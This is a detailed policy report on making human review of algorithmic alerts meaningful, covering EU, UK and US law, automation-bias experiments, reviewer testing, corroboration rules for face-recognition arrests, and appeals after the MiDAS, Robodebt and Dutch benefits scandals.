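The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The EU's Law Enforcement Directive similarly restricts automated decisions by police.

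In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made the GDPR rule harder to avoid, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores lenders use when deciding on loans. As Laux and Ruschemeier explain the judgment, the rule applies if the final decision was decisively based on the automated one, even if the person responsible had the power to decide otherwise. By that reasoning, a bank that closes nearly every account its software flags could be making automated decisions even though an analyst signs off each closure. The court was considering loans, so how far the judgment extends to trafficking alerts is uncertain.

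Breaking these rules can be expensive. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about its drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case. Euronext reports that Uber had temporarily suspended drivers it suspected of fraud, including some whose journeys its systems had flagged for unnecessary detours. The Dutch authority said that computers had also permanently removed some drivers with low ratings. Uber denied this, saying that permanent removals always involved human review. Without records of what its reviewers did, an organisation would find such a dispute hard to win.

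### Article 14 and the duty of awareness

The EU's AI Act goes further by regulating the software's design. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, suppliers of high-risk systems must enable reviewers to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Suppliers must also enable reviewers to "remain aware" of automation bias, a term the Act uses.

A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face from a distance. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. However, EU or national law can exempt police, border and immigration authorities where lawmakers consider the rule disproportionate. The authorities most likely to arrest or deport someone after a wrong match may therefore be exempt.

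None of this applies yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 moved the start date for high-risk systems in fields such as law enforcement from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The new date also covers biometric systems, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, so the two-person rule will not apply until then either.

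Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that a duty of awareness will achieve much on its own. Suppliers may read it as a duty to warn users that automation bias exists. Skitka's flight experiment suggests that such warnings may do little good.

The duty also falls on organisations that control only some of the causes. A supplier designs the screen and writes the instructions, but a police force or bank decides how many alerts each person handles. Article 26 of the Act requires these users to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 26 does not mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that lawyers should read the two articles together.

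A breach would be difficult to prove, because one bad decision rarely shows that a reviewer was biased. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who might check the timing of a reviewer's decisions for signs of inattention. Suppliers of some systems can also avoid the duties by judging for themselves that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only supports a human assessment. This is a weak reason for an exemption, because automation bias occurs when people rely too much on software meant only to support them.

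Article 14 is also one-sided, because it names automation bias but not algorithm aversion. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that suppliers may therefore design systems that encourage people to reject too many outputs. They see this as a possible choice to protect human autonomy while accepting some human error. In trafficking work, those errors would include dismissing alerts that had correctly identified victims.

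### "Meaningful" involvement in Britain

Britain rewrote its version of these rules in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The same test has applied to police since February 2026, through amendments to the *Data Protection Act 2018*.

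The law allows many solely automated decisions with safeguards: organisations must tell people about the decision, let them respond to and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. Inside Privacy quotes the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), as describing a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Tighter restrictions apply to sensitive data, which may matter for trafficking alerts that draw on ethnicity or biometric data. Police can withhold the safeguards where necessary to avoid harming an investigation, as long as they reconsider the decision, with meaningful human involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable.

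The ICO explains what makes human review "meaningful" in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Reviewers should have the training to understand the system and the authority to change the decision, and they should consider the relevant data. They must review every case before the decision takes effect, so spot checks are not enough. The organisation should record how the reviewer was involved. The ICO gives freezing a bank account as an example of a decision that can be significant enough for the rules to apply. Police come under separate guidance.

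The table compares three legal tests. The last is looser because it depends on whether a person had the opportunity to intervene.

| Law | When a decision counts as automated |
| --- | --- |
| EU GDPR after the SCHUFA judgment | The final decision was decisively based on the automated one |
| UK law for banks, councils and police | No human was meaningfully involved in taking the decision |
| UK law for intelligence services | The process gave no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision |

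An analyst who approves every alert within five seconds would satisfy the intelligence services' test, but probably not the ICO's. The British rules cover only significant decisions, and it is unclear whether a single police visit to a sex worker would count as one. Organisations' practice also differs from the law. In an assessment of its own guidance, the ICO (2026) cites evidence of "inconsistent implementation" of meaningful involvement.

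### Review in the United States

Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House Office of Management and Budget in April 2025, requires US federal agencies to ensure suitable human oversight when an AI system's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The memorandum does not bind local police or private banks.

States have added their own rules. Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact government decisions that involve facial recognition. Wisconsin's supreme court allowed a judge to use COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, in sentencing a man named Loomis. The court reasoned that judges keep their discretion, and it upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

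Green finds this reasoning contradictory. If the score is not allowed to change a sentence, there is no reason to show it to the judge. If it is meant to improve sentences, it has to change some of them, and the court needs to know whether judges use it well. The same dilemma applies to a police force that defends its trafficking alerts by saying officers would have reached the same conclusions without them.

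### How to recognise a real review

The laws suggest some practical tests of whether a review is real, and the studies suggest others.

A reviewer needs independent information, which is evidence that the software did not use. This test has the best support from the field, from child-protection staff and from the officers who recognised a false positive in the first STIM trial. An auditor could check which outside records a reviewer opened before deciding. A reviewer who usually opens none is probably repeating the software's analysis.

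Reviewers need **enough time** to use that information. The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Reviews of the research link workload and time pressure to greater reliance on machines, but interruptions made no difference in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and his colleagues. Even a reviewer with no automation bias needs time to search other records. If she gave each of 20 daily alerts the 12 minutes that teams in Douglas County spent on a report, she would need four hours a day. Time stamps can reveal a nominal review, since nobody can check a phone number against police files in five seconds. But a longer review isn't necessarily a real one, because the reviewer may have spent ten minutes reading the software's own explanation.

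Both the AI Act and the ICO's guidance call for reviewers to have the **authority to refuse** a system's output. Without it, a reviewer cannot change the outcome. But Green's evidence about judges shows that authority does not improve judgment. A refusal also has to reach the people who would otherwise act, which reportedly did not happen in the Baltimore crisp-packet case.

Reviewers' authority to reject an alert means less if using it can get them into trouble, so there should be **no penalty for refusing**. The evidence for this test is thin. The apparent effect of mistaken mandatory flags in Allegheny County may be due to chance. Marciniak's interviews show that English officers feared blame for disregarding a high score, but they don't show how many decisions this fear changed.

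Removing every obstacle to overriding an alert would create a different risk, because reviewers could dismiss real victims without thinking. Green lists written reasons and supervisors' approval for overrides among the measures researchers should test. A unit could instead ask for a short written reason whether the reviewer accepts or dismisses the alert, so that neither choice is easier.

**Feedback on outcomes** has the weakest direct evidence. The case for it rests mainly on the reasoning that reviewers cannot correct bad habits if they never learn what happened. A bank analyst would learn more from a short account of what officers found than from the final charge, which may understate the offence.

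An organisation could meet all these conditions and still have reviewers who cannot tell right alerts from wrong ones. The decisive test is therefore whether they **override a larger share of wrong alerts than of right ones**. Some official guidance looks only at how often people disagree with the software and, according to Green, warns that a decision may count as solely automated if they agree too often. A raw acceptance rate is easy to misread, as the reported 95% acceptance of VioGén scores in Spain shows, and a reviewer can lower it by rejecting alerts at random.

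### What a first reviewer can achieve

Of the example tool's 1,140 alerts, 160 are correct and 980 are wrong. The table compares five reviewers who pass different shares of each, to show how much the results of review depend on telling correct alerts from wrong ones.

| What the reviewer passes | Correct alerts passed | Wrong alerts passed | Alerts rejected | Share of passed alerts that are correct |
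| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 160 | 980 | 0 | 14% |
| 90% of both kinds | 144 | 882 | 114 | 14% |
| Half of both kinds | 80 | 490 | 570 | 14% |
| 90% of correct alerts, half of wrong ones | 144 | 490 | 506 | 23% |
| 90% of correct alerts, 10% of wrong ones | 144 | 98 | 898 | 60% |

The reviewer who passes 90% of both correct and false alerts overrides the software 114 times, but the alerts she passes are no more reliable than the full set. She spares 98 wrongly flagged people and dismisses 16 correct alerts, about the same result as discarding every tenth alert unread.

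The reviewers in the third and fourth rows each reject about half of all alerts and pass 490 wrong ones. But the reviewer in the third row dismisses 80 correct alerts, while the one in the fourth dismisses only 16. An auditor who looked only at how often each reviewer overrode the software would see little difference between them.

A short formula shows how much a review improves the alerts. Suppose the reviewer passes a share *c* of the correct alerts and a share *w* of the wrong ones. Then:

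correct alerts passed ÷ wrong alerts passed = (160 ÷ 980) × (*c* ÷ *w*)

Only the ratio *c* ÷ *w* changes the quality of the alerts. It is 1 in the first three rows, 1.8 in the fourth and 9 in the last. At least half the passed alerts are correct only if the ratio is about 6.1 or higher. A reviewer who passes 90% of the correct alerts would have to reject about 85% of the wrong ones to reach that ratio.

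Review that passes 90% of the correct alerts and half of the wrong ones is real by the override test, and it spares 490 people further action. It also sends 490 wrong alerts to whoever acts next, more than three for every correct one. That may be acceptable if the next step is a search of existing records, but if it is a police visit, officers could go to the homes of hundreds of women because of wrong alerts. The review also cannot catch the 40 trafficking advertisements that the tool never flagged.

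### Finding out which kind of reviewer a unit has

A unit cannot calculate these percentages from its ordinary records, because it usually does not know which alerts were correct. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes checks on human oversight ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure how well it works. A checklist can cover training, authority and access to records, but it takes an experiment, or a careful follow-up of passed and rejected alerts, to show whether reviewers distinguish correct alerts from wrong ones. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing people in the actual review process could become the "gold standard" for automation bias, though they doubt that European lawmakers would require it for every high-risk system.

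Police could run such an experiment on closed cases, so that a wrong answer would harm nobody. Reviewers tend to want stronger evidence when real cases are rare, so the test should contain about the same share of correct alerts as their daily work. With 350 cases, about 50 of them correct, a reviewer who forwarded 90% of both correct and wrong alerts would forward 45 correct ones and 270 wrong ones. A reviewer who forwarded half of the wrong alerts would forward only 150, and chance could not plausibly explain a difference that large. At 12 minutes a case, the test would take each reviewer 70 hours, although a unit could divide the cases among several people if it only wanted their average performance.

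A second group could review the same files without seeing the software's alerts. If the group that saw the alerts made more of the software's mistakes, the alerts would be the likely cause.

Closed cases are an imperfect substitute for live ones. The test depends on establishing what happened in each case, which is not always possible even with the investigators' files. The innocent people in those files also attracted an investigator's attention, so their cases may be harder to dismiss than ordinary false alerts. A unit could make the test more realistic by adding independent sex workers' advertisements, with their consent.

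Green proposes requiring evidence of this kind before an agency can use the software. The agency would also have to justify the algorithm in writing, show that its form of human review works, and obtain public approval. Police may object that publishing details would help traffickers avoid detection, which is why STIM's current indicators are kept confidential. But a force could test its reviewers and publish the shares of correct and wrong alerts they passed without revealing any indicators.

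## Second review and other checks before action

After a good first review of the example tool's 1,140 alerts, 144 correct ones and 490 wrong ones remain. If the next step is a police visit, officers would visit many people by mistake, so a force might ask a second person to check each alert first. It could also try to make the first reviewer more careful, or require officers to find other evidence before acting on an alert.

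### Two people watching the same aid

Skitka's *Automation bias and errors* (2000) tests whether two people catch more of a machine's mistakes than one. In the experiment, which Skitka's report to NASA describes in detail, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs on a shorter version of her simulated flights. Both members of a pair had to watch the gauges and the map, but only the pilot pressed buttons. The co-pilot also did multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. As before, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

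Having a partner made no significant difference to students' errors in Skitka's experiment. Skitka had thought a partner might help, since two people have two chances to notice a gauge in the red zone and people often try harder in company. But partners may also distract each other or leave the work to the other person. Across the whole experiment, students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Professional pilots in a companion study at NASA also showed automation bias when they flew in pairs, though that study had no solo pilots for comparison.

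These pairs saw the same instruction at the same moment, and each student may have counted on the other to check it. The result therefore applies more to two officers at one screen than to a colleague who opens the file separately the next day.

### What an independent second reviewer adds

Suppose the second reviewer is as good as the first, so she passes 90% of correct alerts and half of wrong ones. Suppose also that her mistakes are independent, so she is no more likely to pass a wrong alert that the first reviewer passed than any other wrong alert. If police act only on alerts that both reviewers pass, about 130 correct and 245 wrong alerts remain, so 35% are correct. But the reviewers have also rejected 30 of the original 160 correct alerts, 16 at the first review and 14 at the second.

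The table compares her with other second reviewers, on the assumption that each alert a second reviewer really checks takes 12 minutes. That is the average discussion time in Douglas County's child-protection meetings.

| What the second reviewer does | Correct alerts left | Wrong alerts left | Share correct | Extra time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agrees with every verdict | 144 | 490 | 23% | Almost none |
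| Copies half of the verdicts and judges the rest independently | 137 | 368 | 27% | 63 hours |
| Judges every passed alert independently | 130 | 245 | 35% | 127 hours |
| Rechecks only the rejected alerts and restores those she would have passed | 158 | 735 | 18% | 101 hours |

The reviewer who always agrees changes no decisions, although the unit can now claim that two people checked every alert. The independent reviewer spares about 17 wrongly flagged people for each correct alert she dismisses. That trade-off is probably worthwhile before an arrest, but less clearly before a search of existing records. Her review also takes 127 hours, more than three weeks of full-time work for one person, and some advertisements will have changed or disappeared by then.

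A unit that is most concerned about missing victims could use its second reviewer as shown in the last row. This would recover 14 correct alerts but also send on 245 more wrong ones.

The 35% is a best case, because reviewers' mistakes are rarely independent. One competent reviewer has already accepted the 490 wrong alerts. If both reviewers rely on the same misleading indicators, the second will probably accept the same alerts, even without discussing them with the first.

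### Hiding the first verdict

Seeing a colleague's verdict makes the second reviewer's mistakes even less independent of the first's. Some forensic and medical evidence supports this, though it concerns verdicts from machines. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) describes a 2012 experiment in which fingerprint examiners compared prints with a computer's list of possible matches. They were more likely to declare a false match with a print near the top of the list. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions from a supposed AI product misled even experienced radiologists.

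Neither experiment compared second examiners who knew a colleague's answer with those who did not. However, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that people were no more inclined to follow an algorithm than to follow a human expert, so a colleague's answer could influence a second examiner about as much as an algorithm's would.

The software can hide the first verdict until the second reviewer has recorded her own. But she will still know that verdict if she receives only the alerts her colleague passed, so the unit could mix in some that he rejected. Adding 100 of the 506 rejected alerts would take her another 20 hours, and would also show the unit how often the two disagree about dismissals. The EU's future rule that two people must separately confirm a biometric match would be stronger if neither could see the other's answer.

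Hiding the first reviewer's verdict from the second does not help if both are answering the wrong question. The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) describes how police arrested Nick, a supermarket manager in Jacksonville, after a sting against people who solicit children online. Someone had taken his photographs from the internet and sent them to an undercover officer posing as a 13-year-old girl. Facial recognition correctly identified Nick as the man in the photographs, and a second examiner would have been right to confirm the match, but nobody established who had sent the messages.

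A judge then signed the arrest warrant, and prosecutors pursued the case. Nick spent a night in jail and had to live apart from his children, and the case cost the family $45,000 in lost wages and legal fees. The deputies, the judge and the prosecutors could all have stopped it. According to The Florida Trib, the police had not done the investigating that would have led them to the real sender.

A trafficker can copy photographs, so a face match may correctly identify the person pictured in a sex advertisement without showing that anyone is selling that person. A second reviewer with access to phone records or a support worker's notes could therefore be more useful than one who looks at the same faces more carefully.

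### Making reviewers accountable

Making the existing reviewer more careful would cost less than adding a second one. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) made some pilots accountable for their work during simulated flights in airline-type cockpits, but this did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt more accountable did perform better. This does not show that the feeling improved their flying, since careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

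Other results are more favourable. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) reported benefits in two groups of participants, again for those who saw themselves as accountable. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, cites an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000 as evidence that accountability can improve performance, but finds surprisingly little research on how accountability works between people and machines.

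A police force would have to decide what to hold its reviewers accountable for. The English officers whom Marciniak interviewed felt accountable mainly for ignoring a high score. Holding reviewers accountable for accuracy would avoid this one-sided pressure, but supervisors can only do that if they later learn which alerts were correct, and in trafficking work they often don't.

She can check the same day which records a reviewer opened and what he wrote about them. If each written reason took five minutes, writing them for all 1,140 alerts would take 95 hours. Requiring them only for forwarded alerts would take less time but could lead reviewers to miss more victims.

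### Training people about their own mistakes

Skitka's experiment with pairs also tested training. The researchers told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map, and told the other two groups that they had to. They also told the third group that people tend to rely too much on such aids, described omission and commission errors, and explained how to avoid both. Half of the students in each group also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

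| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
| --- | --- |
| Students could check | 3.84 |
| Students must check | 3.31 |
| Students must check, with an explanation of automation bias | 2.59 |

The explanation reduced commission errors by about a third compared with the usual training. Neither an order to check on its own nor the "Verify" prompt had a reliable effect. The explanation's effect is more encouraging for the AI Act's duty of awareness than Skitka's other study, in which students followed the aid even though they underrated its accuracy. Knowing how people go wrong may help more than knowing that the machine makes mistakes.

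Still, the trained students followed 43% of the wrong instructions, and Skitka tested them in the same session as the training, so the benefit may fade. The training also did not reduce omission errors. Seeing an instruction on the screen can remind people to check it, but nothing prompts them to look for an event that the aid fails to announce. Trafficking reviewers would face the same difficulty with the 40 advertisements that the example tool never flagged.

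Trainers could also make the software give wrong answers during practice. Trainees would then encounter the first failure, which Wickens and his colleagues studied, in a classroom rather than on a live case. But trainees who see too many failures may stop trusting correct output as well. The method would suit bank analysts or officers who use fairly reliable face matching. People who review risk scores may already see false alerts every day, so they need practice telling false alerts from correct ones, with answers established from closed cases.

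### Deciding before seeing the advice

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested ways of making people think before they accept a machine's answer. They recruited 260 people online and analysed the results of 199. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

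Some participants saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others used one of three designs intended to make them think first. They had to give their own answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. The table shows how well people picked out the ingredient.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Designs that make people think first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
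| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The thinking designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, but when the AI was wrong, people who used them still did much worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that accuracy on the other questions fell from about 72% to 67%. This is a rough estimate, and the difference may be due to chance, but making people more sceptical would naturally lead them to reject some good advice too.

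Results did not differ significantly among the three thinking designs, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than waiting or asking.

Participants found the thinking designs more complex than seeing the suggestion at once, and they tended to do worse with the designs they trusted and liked. A bank that chose its alert screen by asking analysts which they preferred might therefore choose the one that lets more mistakes through.

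Even if the exact score is hidden, a reviewer who receives a trafficking alert knows before reading the file that the score was high enough to trigger it. To get an independent first judgment, the unit would have to mix flagged and unflagged cases in one queue. Mixing them in equal numbers would double the number of files she has to read. She might find a few victims that the software had missed, though in the example only one unflagged advertisement in about 220 involves trafficking.

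### Planting test alerts

Mixing invented cases into the daily queue would let a unit measure how well its reviewers work under normal conditions. Airport security does something similar by projecting pictures of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage.

Planting more wrong alerts gives a more precise estimate of how often a reviewer rejects them, but takes more of her time. If she rejected 25 of 50 alerts planted over several months, her true rejection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%. If she rejected 100 of 200, the range would narrow to between 43% and 57%. At 12 minutes each, 50 alerts would take ten hours and 200 would take 40, during which real alerts would wait.

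Some of the alerts planted to test reviewers must be correct, since otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. The invented people in these alerts also need convincing records, because if reviewers learn that a phone number with no history means a test, the unit will be measuring their skill at spotting tests. The unit has to remove every planted alert before it reaches another organisation, because an officer who receives one might visit a real address.

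Test alerts measure reviewers' vigilance, and may improve it if reviewers know that tests are mixed in. They cannot show whether the unit's criteria for a correct alert are right, because whoever writes the test cases may rely on the same misleading indicators as the reviewers.

### Rules that require other evidence

Police departments often describe a face match as a lead that officers must corroborate before making an arrest. To check whether officers did so, The Washington Post identified 75 US departments that used facial recognition, 40 of which provided records of cases that had led to arrests. Records from 23 departments were detailed enough to judge, and 15 of those departments had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against the department's own rules. This count does not measure how many of the arrests were mistaken, and departments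 with more detailed records may differ from the rest.

The Post's investigation included Florence, Kentucky, where police had made four such arrests. The local prosecutor said that officers should be free to use common sense. In January 2025, police in Florida arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio on a Florence warrant over a bad cheque. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, a Spanish-language account of the resulting lawsuit, says that he was at work in Nebraska when another man presented the cheque. The detective had written that he found Osorio's police photograph "using investigative tools", without mentioning facial recognition. Anyone reviewing the case from that document could not have known that the main evidence was a software match.

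In November 2026, a federal judge let Osorio's case against the detective proceed. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The ruling came before the facts were tested at trial. If other courts agree, officers who ignore the corroboration requirement may risk being sued as well as breaking department policy.

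Even an officer who follows such a rule may accept evidence that only seems independent. The usual example is a photo lineup, in which a witness sees the matched person's picture among several others. The software picks people who look like the offender, so a witness may choose the wrong person because of the same resemblance. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), quoted in Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026), adds that police choose the other pictures because they resemble the matched person, who may then be the only one in the lineup who looks very much like the offender.

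The man in that report, Jalil Richardson, lived 400 miles from the crime, and time cards showed he was at work when it happened. Reason could identify only one other investigative step, a lineup, although the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office said it was wrong to assume that the match had decided the matter.

Officers can also find contrary evidence and go ahead anyway. Police arrested Robert Dillon, based on a face match and a lineup, after a man tried to lure a child away at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach. Dillon lived 300 miles from the restaurant. WUWF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful* (2026), which draws on his lawsuit, reports that an employee had called the suspect a regular customer and that number-plate cameras had no record of Dillon's car in the area. A rule that requires only supporting evidence would not have made police consider the evidence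 against the match.

### Detroit's settlement

Detroit adopted a stricter rule after its police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for shoplifting. A state examiner had picked him out of hundreds of possible matches. A shop employee who had seen only the surveillance video, not the theft itself, then chose his photograph from a lineup. White (2024) reports in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* that the city agreed to pay Williams $300,000 and change its procedures.

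Requiring more sign-offs was not enough to prevent arrests after wrong matches. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) quotes the Detroit police department as saying that, after Williams's arrest, it wrote a policy requiring three independent sign-offs. In 2023, the department still arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after another wrong match.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) contains the new terms. Two examiners and a supervisor must approve a match, and officers also need reliable evidence beyond the match and a lineup before they make an arrest. Officers may not put a photograph from a face search into a lineup, and they need an independent reason to hold one. Any warrant request must include a report explaining how the match was made and why it might be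 wrong, which addresses the kind of omission alleged in Kentucky. The court can enforce the agreement for four years.

The directive tells the first examiner to "corroborate" a match with a colleague, which suggests the second examiner knows the first one's conclusion. The requirement for evidence from outside the face search is probably the more valuable protection.

The evidence on compliance is incomplete. Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) lists nine searches that year up to 28 December, of which one produced a lead and none broke the policy. These figures are self-reported and cover searches, whereas the central rule concerns arrests. BridgeDetroit reports that police have no data on how many searches led to an arrest or conviction. The department has finished the audit of earlier cases that the settlement required, but could not immediately provide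 a summary of the findings.

Detroit's use of the technology has fallen, from 115 police search requests in 2020 to 28 in 2024. BridgeDetroit puts the drop from 2023 to 2025 at 91%. The police department attributes the decline to the new rules. Fewer searches give police fewer chances to arrest the wrong person, but some of the searches they no longer run might have helped solve violent crimes, and the published figures cannot show how many.

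A similar rule for trafficking alerts would have to cover police visits and account closures, since these can harm people even without an arrest. Suppose reviewers could find outside evidence for 70% of the 144 correct alerts that remain after the first review, and misleading evidence for 5% of the 490 wrong ones. About 101 correct and 25 wrong alerts would then meet the rule, so 80% of the alerts that met it would be correct. The other 43 correct alerts would not lead to action, though officers could keep investigating them. For a possible match with a missing child, even a day's delay could be dangerous, so it would make more sense to start a search at once and require corroboration only before an arrest.

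## Appeals and correction after action

Some wrong alerts will get past even careful reviewers and lead to a police visit, a closed account or an investigation. The person affected often knows at once that the alert was wrong, and may have evidence that no reviewer saw. An appeal lets them present that evidence, provided they learn of the decision and someone who can change it will consider what they say.

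### What an appeal needs

A working appeal needs notice of the decision, reasons for it, access to the evidence, an independent decision-maker and a remedy.

Notice matters first because appeals have deadlines. A state audit found that in 2014 Michigan's unemployment agency did not properly notify people whom its software had accused of fraud, so they could not appeal in time (Open Minds, *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud*, 2017).

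The reasons given for an action have to be specific enough for the person affected to answer them. A bank customer can do little about "unusual activity", but if the bank names her payments to Vivastreet, she can show that she was advertising a computer for sale. People also need to see the evidence itself, because a summary may leave out the weakest part. The Kentucky detective's account of the evidence against Alain Vizcay Osorio, for example, left out the face match.

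Many appeal systems start with an internal review rather than an independent one. Since 2013, most people who dispute a British benefit decision have had to ask the department that made it to reconsider before they can appeal to a tribunal, according to Child Poverty Action Group's *'Mandatory Reconsideration' in 2024* (2024). An internal review can be quick, but the second official may share the first one's assumptions.

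A successful appeal must also lead to a remedy. Blanche Jackson successfully appealed a finding of unemployment fraud in Michigan, but the state still said she owed $4,000, according to Michigan Public's *Rep. Levin* (2016). After a trafficking alert, a bank can reopen an account. A police visit can't be undone, so the most useful remedy may be to correct the record so that the same alert does not bring officers back.

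### What a person can contest after a trafficking alert

The table gives the broad position in Britain and the United States, though the details vary from place to place.

| Action | What the person learns | What she can contest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Police stop | That police stopped her, but perhaps not that software or a tip prompted it | Any charge, in court; the stop itself, through a complaint or lawsuit |
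| Welfare visit | That officers came, but perhaps not why | The officers' conduct, through a complaint |
| Child-protection investigation | That someone has raised a concern, once an investigator contacts the family | The removal of a child, in court; the decision to investigate is harder to challenge |
| Account closure | That the account has closed, often without the reason | The closure, through a complaint to the bank and then, in Britain, to the Financial Ombudsman Service |
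| Immigration referral | Possibly nothing until officials contact her | A later decision to remove her, more easily than the referral |

In most of these cases, the person can contest what an authority did but not the alert that led to it. A welfare visit may not involve a formal decision that the person could appeal. Alek Schott had to sue a Texas county to learn how a tip about his journey had led to the search of his truck.

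Some of this secrecy has a good reason, because telling a suspected trafficker about an alert could lead him to move his victims or destroy evidence. British law also restricts what a bank may reveal to a customer it has reported. Police or banks could delay notice until the danger has passed, but an innocent customer would still have no account or explanation in the meantime.

The safeguards for automated decisions in British data protection law do not apply when a human is meaningfully involved. If a bank's analyst properly reviews an alert before the bank closes an account, the bank does not owe the customer those safeguards, even if the analyst is wrong.

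Anyone dissatisfied with how a police force handled their complaint can ask for a review. The IOPC, the police watchdog for England and Wales, received 3,051 review requests in 2025–26, across all types of complaint. A migrant sex worker who fears deportation has an obvious reason not to complain.

### What appeals achieved in three benefits scandals

Better figures on appeals come from public benefits, where three governments had to re-examine many decisions made with the help of software. The Michigan figures below come from the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The Australian figures come from *Accountability and justice*, a report calling for a royal commission, and from The New Daily (2023). The Dutch figures come from Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government's publication service, and from Eerste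 Kamer (2026), a Dutch senate document.

| | Michigan: MiDAS | Australia: Robodebt | Netherlands: childcare benefits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People involved | 49,910 accused of fraud | About 433,000 charged with debts | About 69,500 applied for redress |
| Result of re-examination | 70% of unappealed fraud findings reversed | Scheme ruled unlawful | Roughly 60% of applicants compensated |
| Share who appealed | About 7% of cases | Not reported | Not reported |
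| Time to correct | Software began in October 2013; review ended in August 2017 | Scheme began in 2015/16; ruling in 2019 and settlement in 2020 | Nearly all assessments done by the end of 2025; damage claims continue |

The 7% is the share of Michigan cases resolved through appeals, with 4,955 resolved that way and 62,784 that nobody appealed. The Dutch 60% is an estimate based on compensation payments. By the end of 2025, the government had paid just over €1.7 billion at an average of €40,400 per affected parent, which implies about 42,000 parents. These parents had sought redress themselves, so 60% is not the error rate among all the parents the tax authority had investigated.

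MiDAS, Michigan's software for processing unemployment claims, made the fraud finding without an investigator in most of the cases the state reviewed. A common mistake was to average someone's wages over a quarter, which could make it seem that they had worked in weeks when they claimed benefits. This mistake caused 72% of the reversals in an interim count, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

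In the final review, the state reversed 85% of the 40,195 computer-only findings. Even among the 22,589 findings that an investigator had handled, it reversed 44%, or almost 10,000. The rate may be lower because investigators prevented many mistakes, but the software may also have sent them stronger cases.

Some people still owed money after a reversal. In most reversals, the state concluded that the person had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud, which may explain Jackson's bill. The agency also reversed findings based on averaged wages if an employer did not supply weekly figures, so some reversals resulted from missing evidence.

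Successful individual appeals did not lead the state to reopen everyone else's cases. According to Government Technology, appeal judges had mentioned a problem with the software's data in many decisions. The agency stopped making automatic findings in August 2015, but it was late 2016 before a partial review found that 93% of the findings it re-examined were wrong. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that this result prompted Congressman Sander Levin to call for a review of all the findings.

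The Australian government made a similar mistake on a larger scale with Robodebt. It averaged people's income over time to decide whether they had been overpaid welfare, then pursued about 381,000 people for repayment, often through private debt collectors. The method itself was faulty, so there is no case-by-case error rate to compare with Michigan's.

People who appealed could win without changing anything for others. Robodebt continued until 2019 despite many tribunal decisions against income averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the royal commission as saying the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". The commission also found that the government avoided bad publicity by not appealing to a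 higher level of the tribunal, where the cases would have become public.

Many other people could not have appealed because they did not know they were under investigation. The New Daily reports that when the government dropped almost 200,000 open reviews in 2022, about 73,000 of those affected did not know about their review.

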